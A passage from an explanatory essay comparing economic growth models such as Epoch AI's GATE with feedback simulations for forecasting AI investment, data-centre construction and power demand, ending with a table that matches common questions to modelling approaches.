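Both kinds of model consist of equations for quantities that accumulate. Compute in *GATE* has inflows and outflows, like capacity in the two-stock investment model, but there is no separate stock of orders. Epoch AI's documentation describes the core of *GATE* as an "automation feedback loop".

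Replacing the planner with a rule that the world invests 1 per cent of its output in AI each year would produce a feedback simulation with the same three modules. Conversely, giving the lenders a full understanding of the market and the order backlog would make the lender simulation close to an economist's model. Sytsma's report already combines the two approaches, using a standard production function but no planner. En-ROADS is a system dynamics model, but it takes underlying economic growth as an external input, as GCAM does.

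An optional setting in *GATE* combines the two methods. The planner underestimates the returns to research, makes a plan for the whole simulation and never revises it in response to the results. The computer then simulates the economy under that plan with the true returns. This allows for mistaken expectations, but only pessimistic ones.

A modeller who combines the two approaches can run the same stocks and loops once with lenders who extrapolate and once with investors who look ahead, and see which conclusions change. If both versions produce a glut, the cause is probably the construction delay or the size of the market. If only the version with extrapolating lenders does, the glut depends on how investors form their expectations.

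### What each approach does best

Growth models keep consistent accounts of resources, whereas the lender simulation does not model where outside finance comes from. If that finance started at $400 billion a year and grew by 23.5 per cent annually, it would pass a tenth of today's world output within 16 years and all of it within 27. In *GATE*, a dollar invested in chips cannot also be consumed or spent on factories. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls the paper's integration of AI engineering with growth economics its greatest strength.

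A growth model also gives a reason for each choice, which matters when policy changes. The rule that lenders close half the gap in their forecasts might fit past data well, but it could stop working if a government guaranteed loans for data centres, because lenders would have less reason to worry about revenue. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the forecasting models of the 1970s. A model in which investors weigh costs and benefits can calculate how a guarantee would change their decisions, provided it describes their aims correctly.

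Windfall Trust describes a growth model in which investment depends on how large a boom firms expect. Researchers can therefore also work backwards from actual spending to what investors would have to believe for it to make sense. That may be a better use of growth theory than asking what a planner would spend.

The best argument for feedback simulations is that people don't behave like the planner. The planner's spending of $25 trillion for 2025 was more than 60 times what the largest cloud companies spent. Investors don't know what AI will be able to do in ten years, data centres wait for power, and voters object to them. A feedback simulation can include these constraints directly, even when nobody has a theory of the best choice. Its weakness is that a modeller can invent a rule to produce almost any result, so each rule needs support from evidence of how people have behaved.

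The table suggests where to start with some common questions about AI.

| Question | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much would output rise if AI did half of all work? | Growth model | Output depends on the scarce tasks that remain |
| What must investors expect if today's spending makes sense? | Growth model | It links investment to expected returns |
| Would a tax on AI hardware make people better off? | Growth model | The answer needs a measure of welfare and investors who adapt |
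| How will data centres compete with other users for power up to 2050? | Market-clearing energy model | Prices and supply have time to adjust |
| How many data centres can open in the next three years? | Feedback simulation | Queues and construction times matter more than long-run prices |
| Could weak revenue cause a slump in orders? | Feedback simulation, repeated with forward-looking investors | The result depends on how investors interpret the news |
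| Will regulation keep up with AI? | Feedback simulation | Political reactions have delays and no market price |
| Could one country's lead become permanent? | Either, with the same loops | The answer depends mainly on loop strengths |
| When will AI be able to do all work? | Neither, without better evidence | Estimates of the compute required differ by eight powers of ten |
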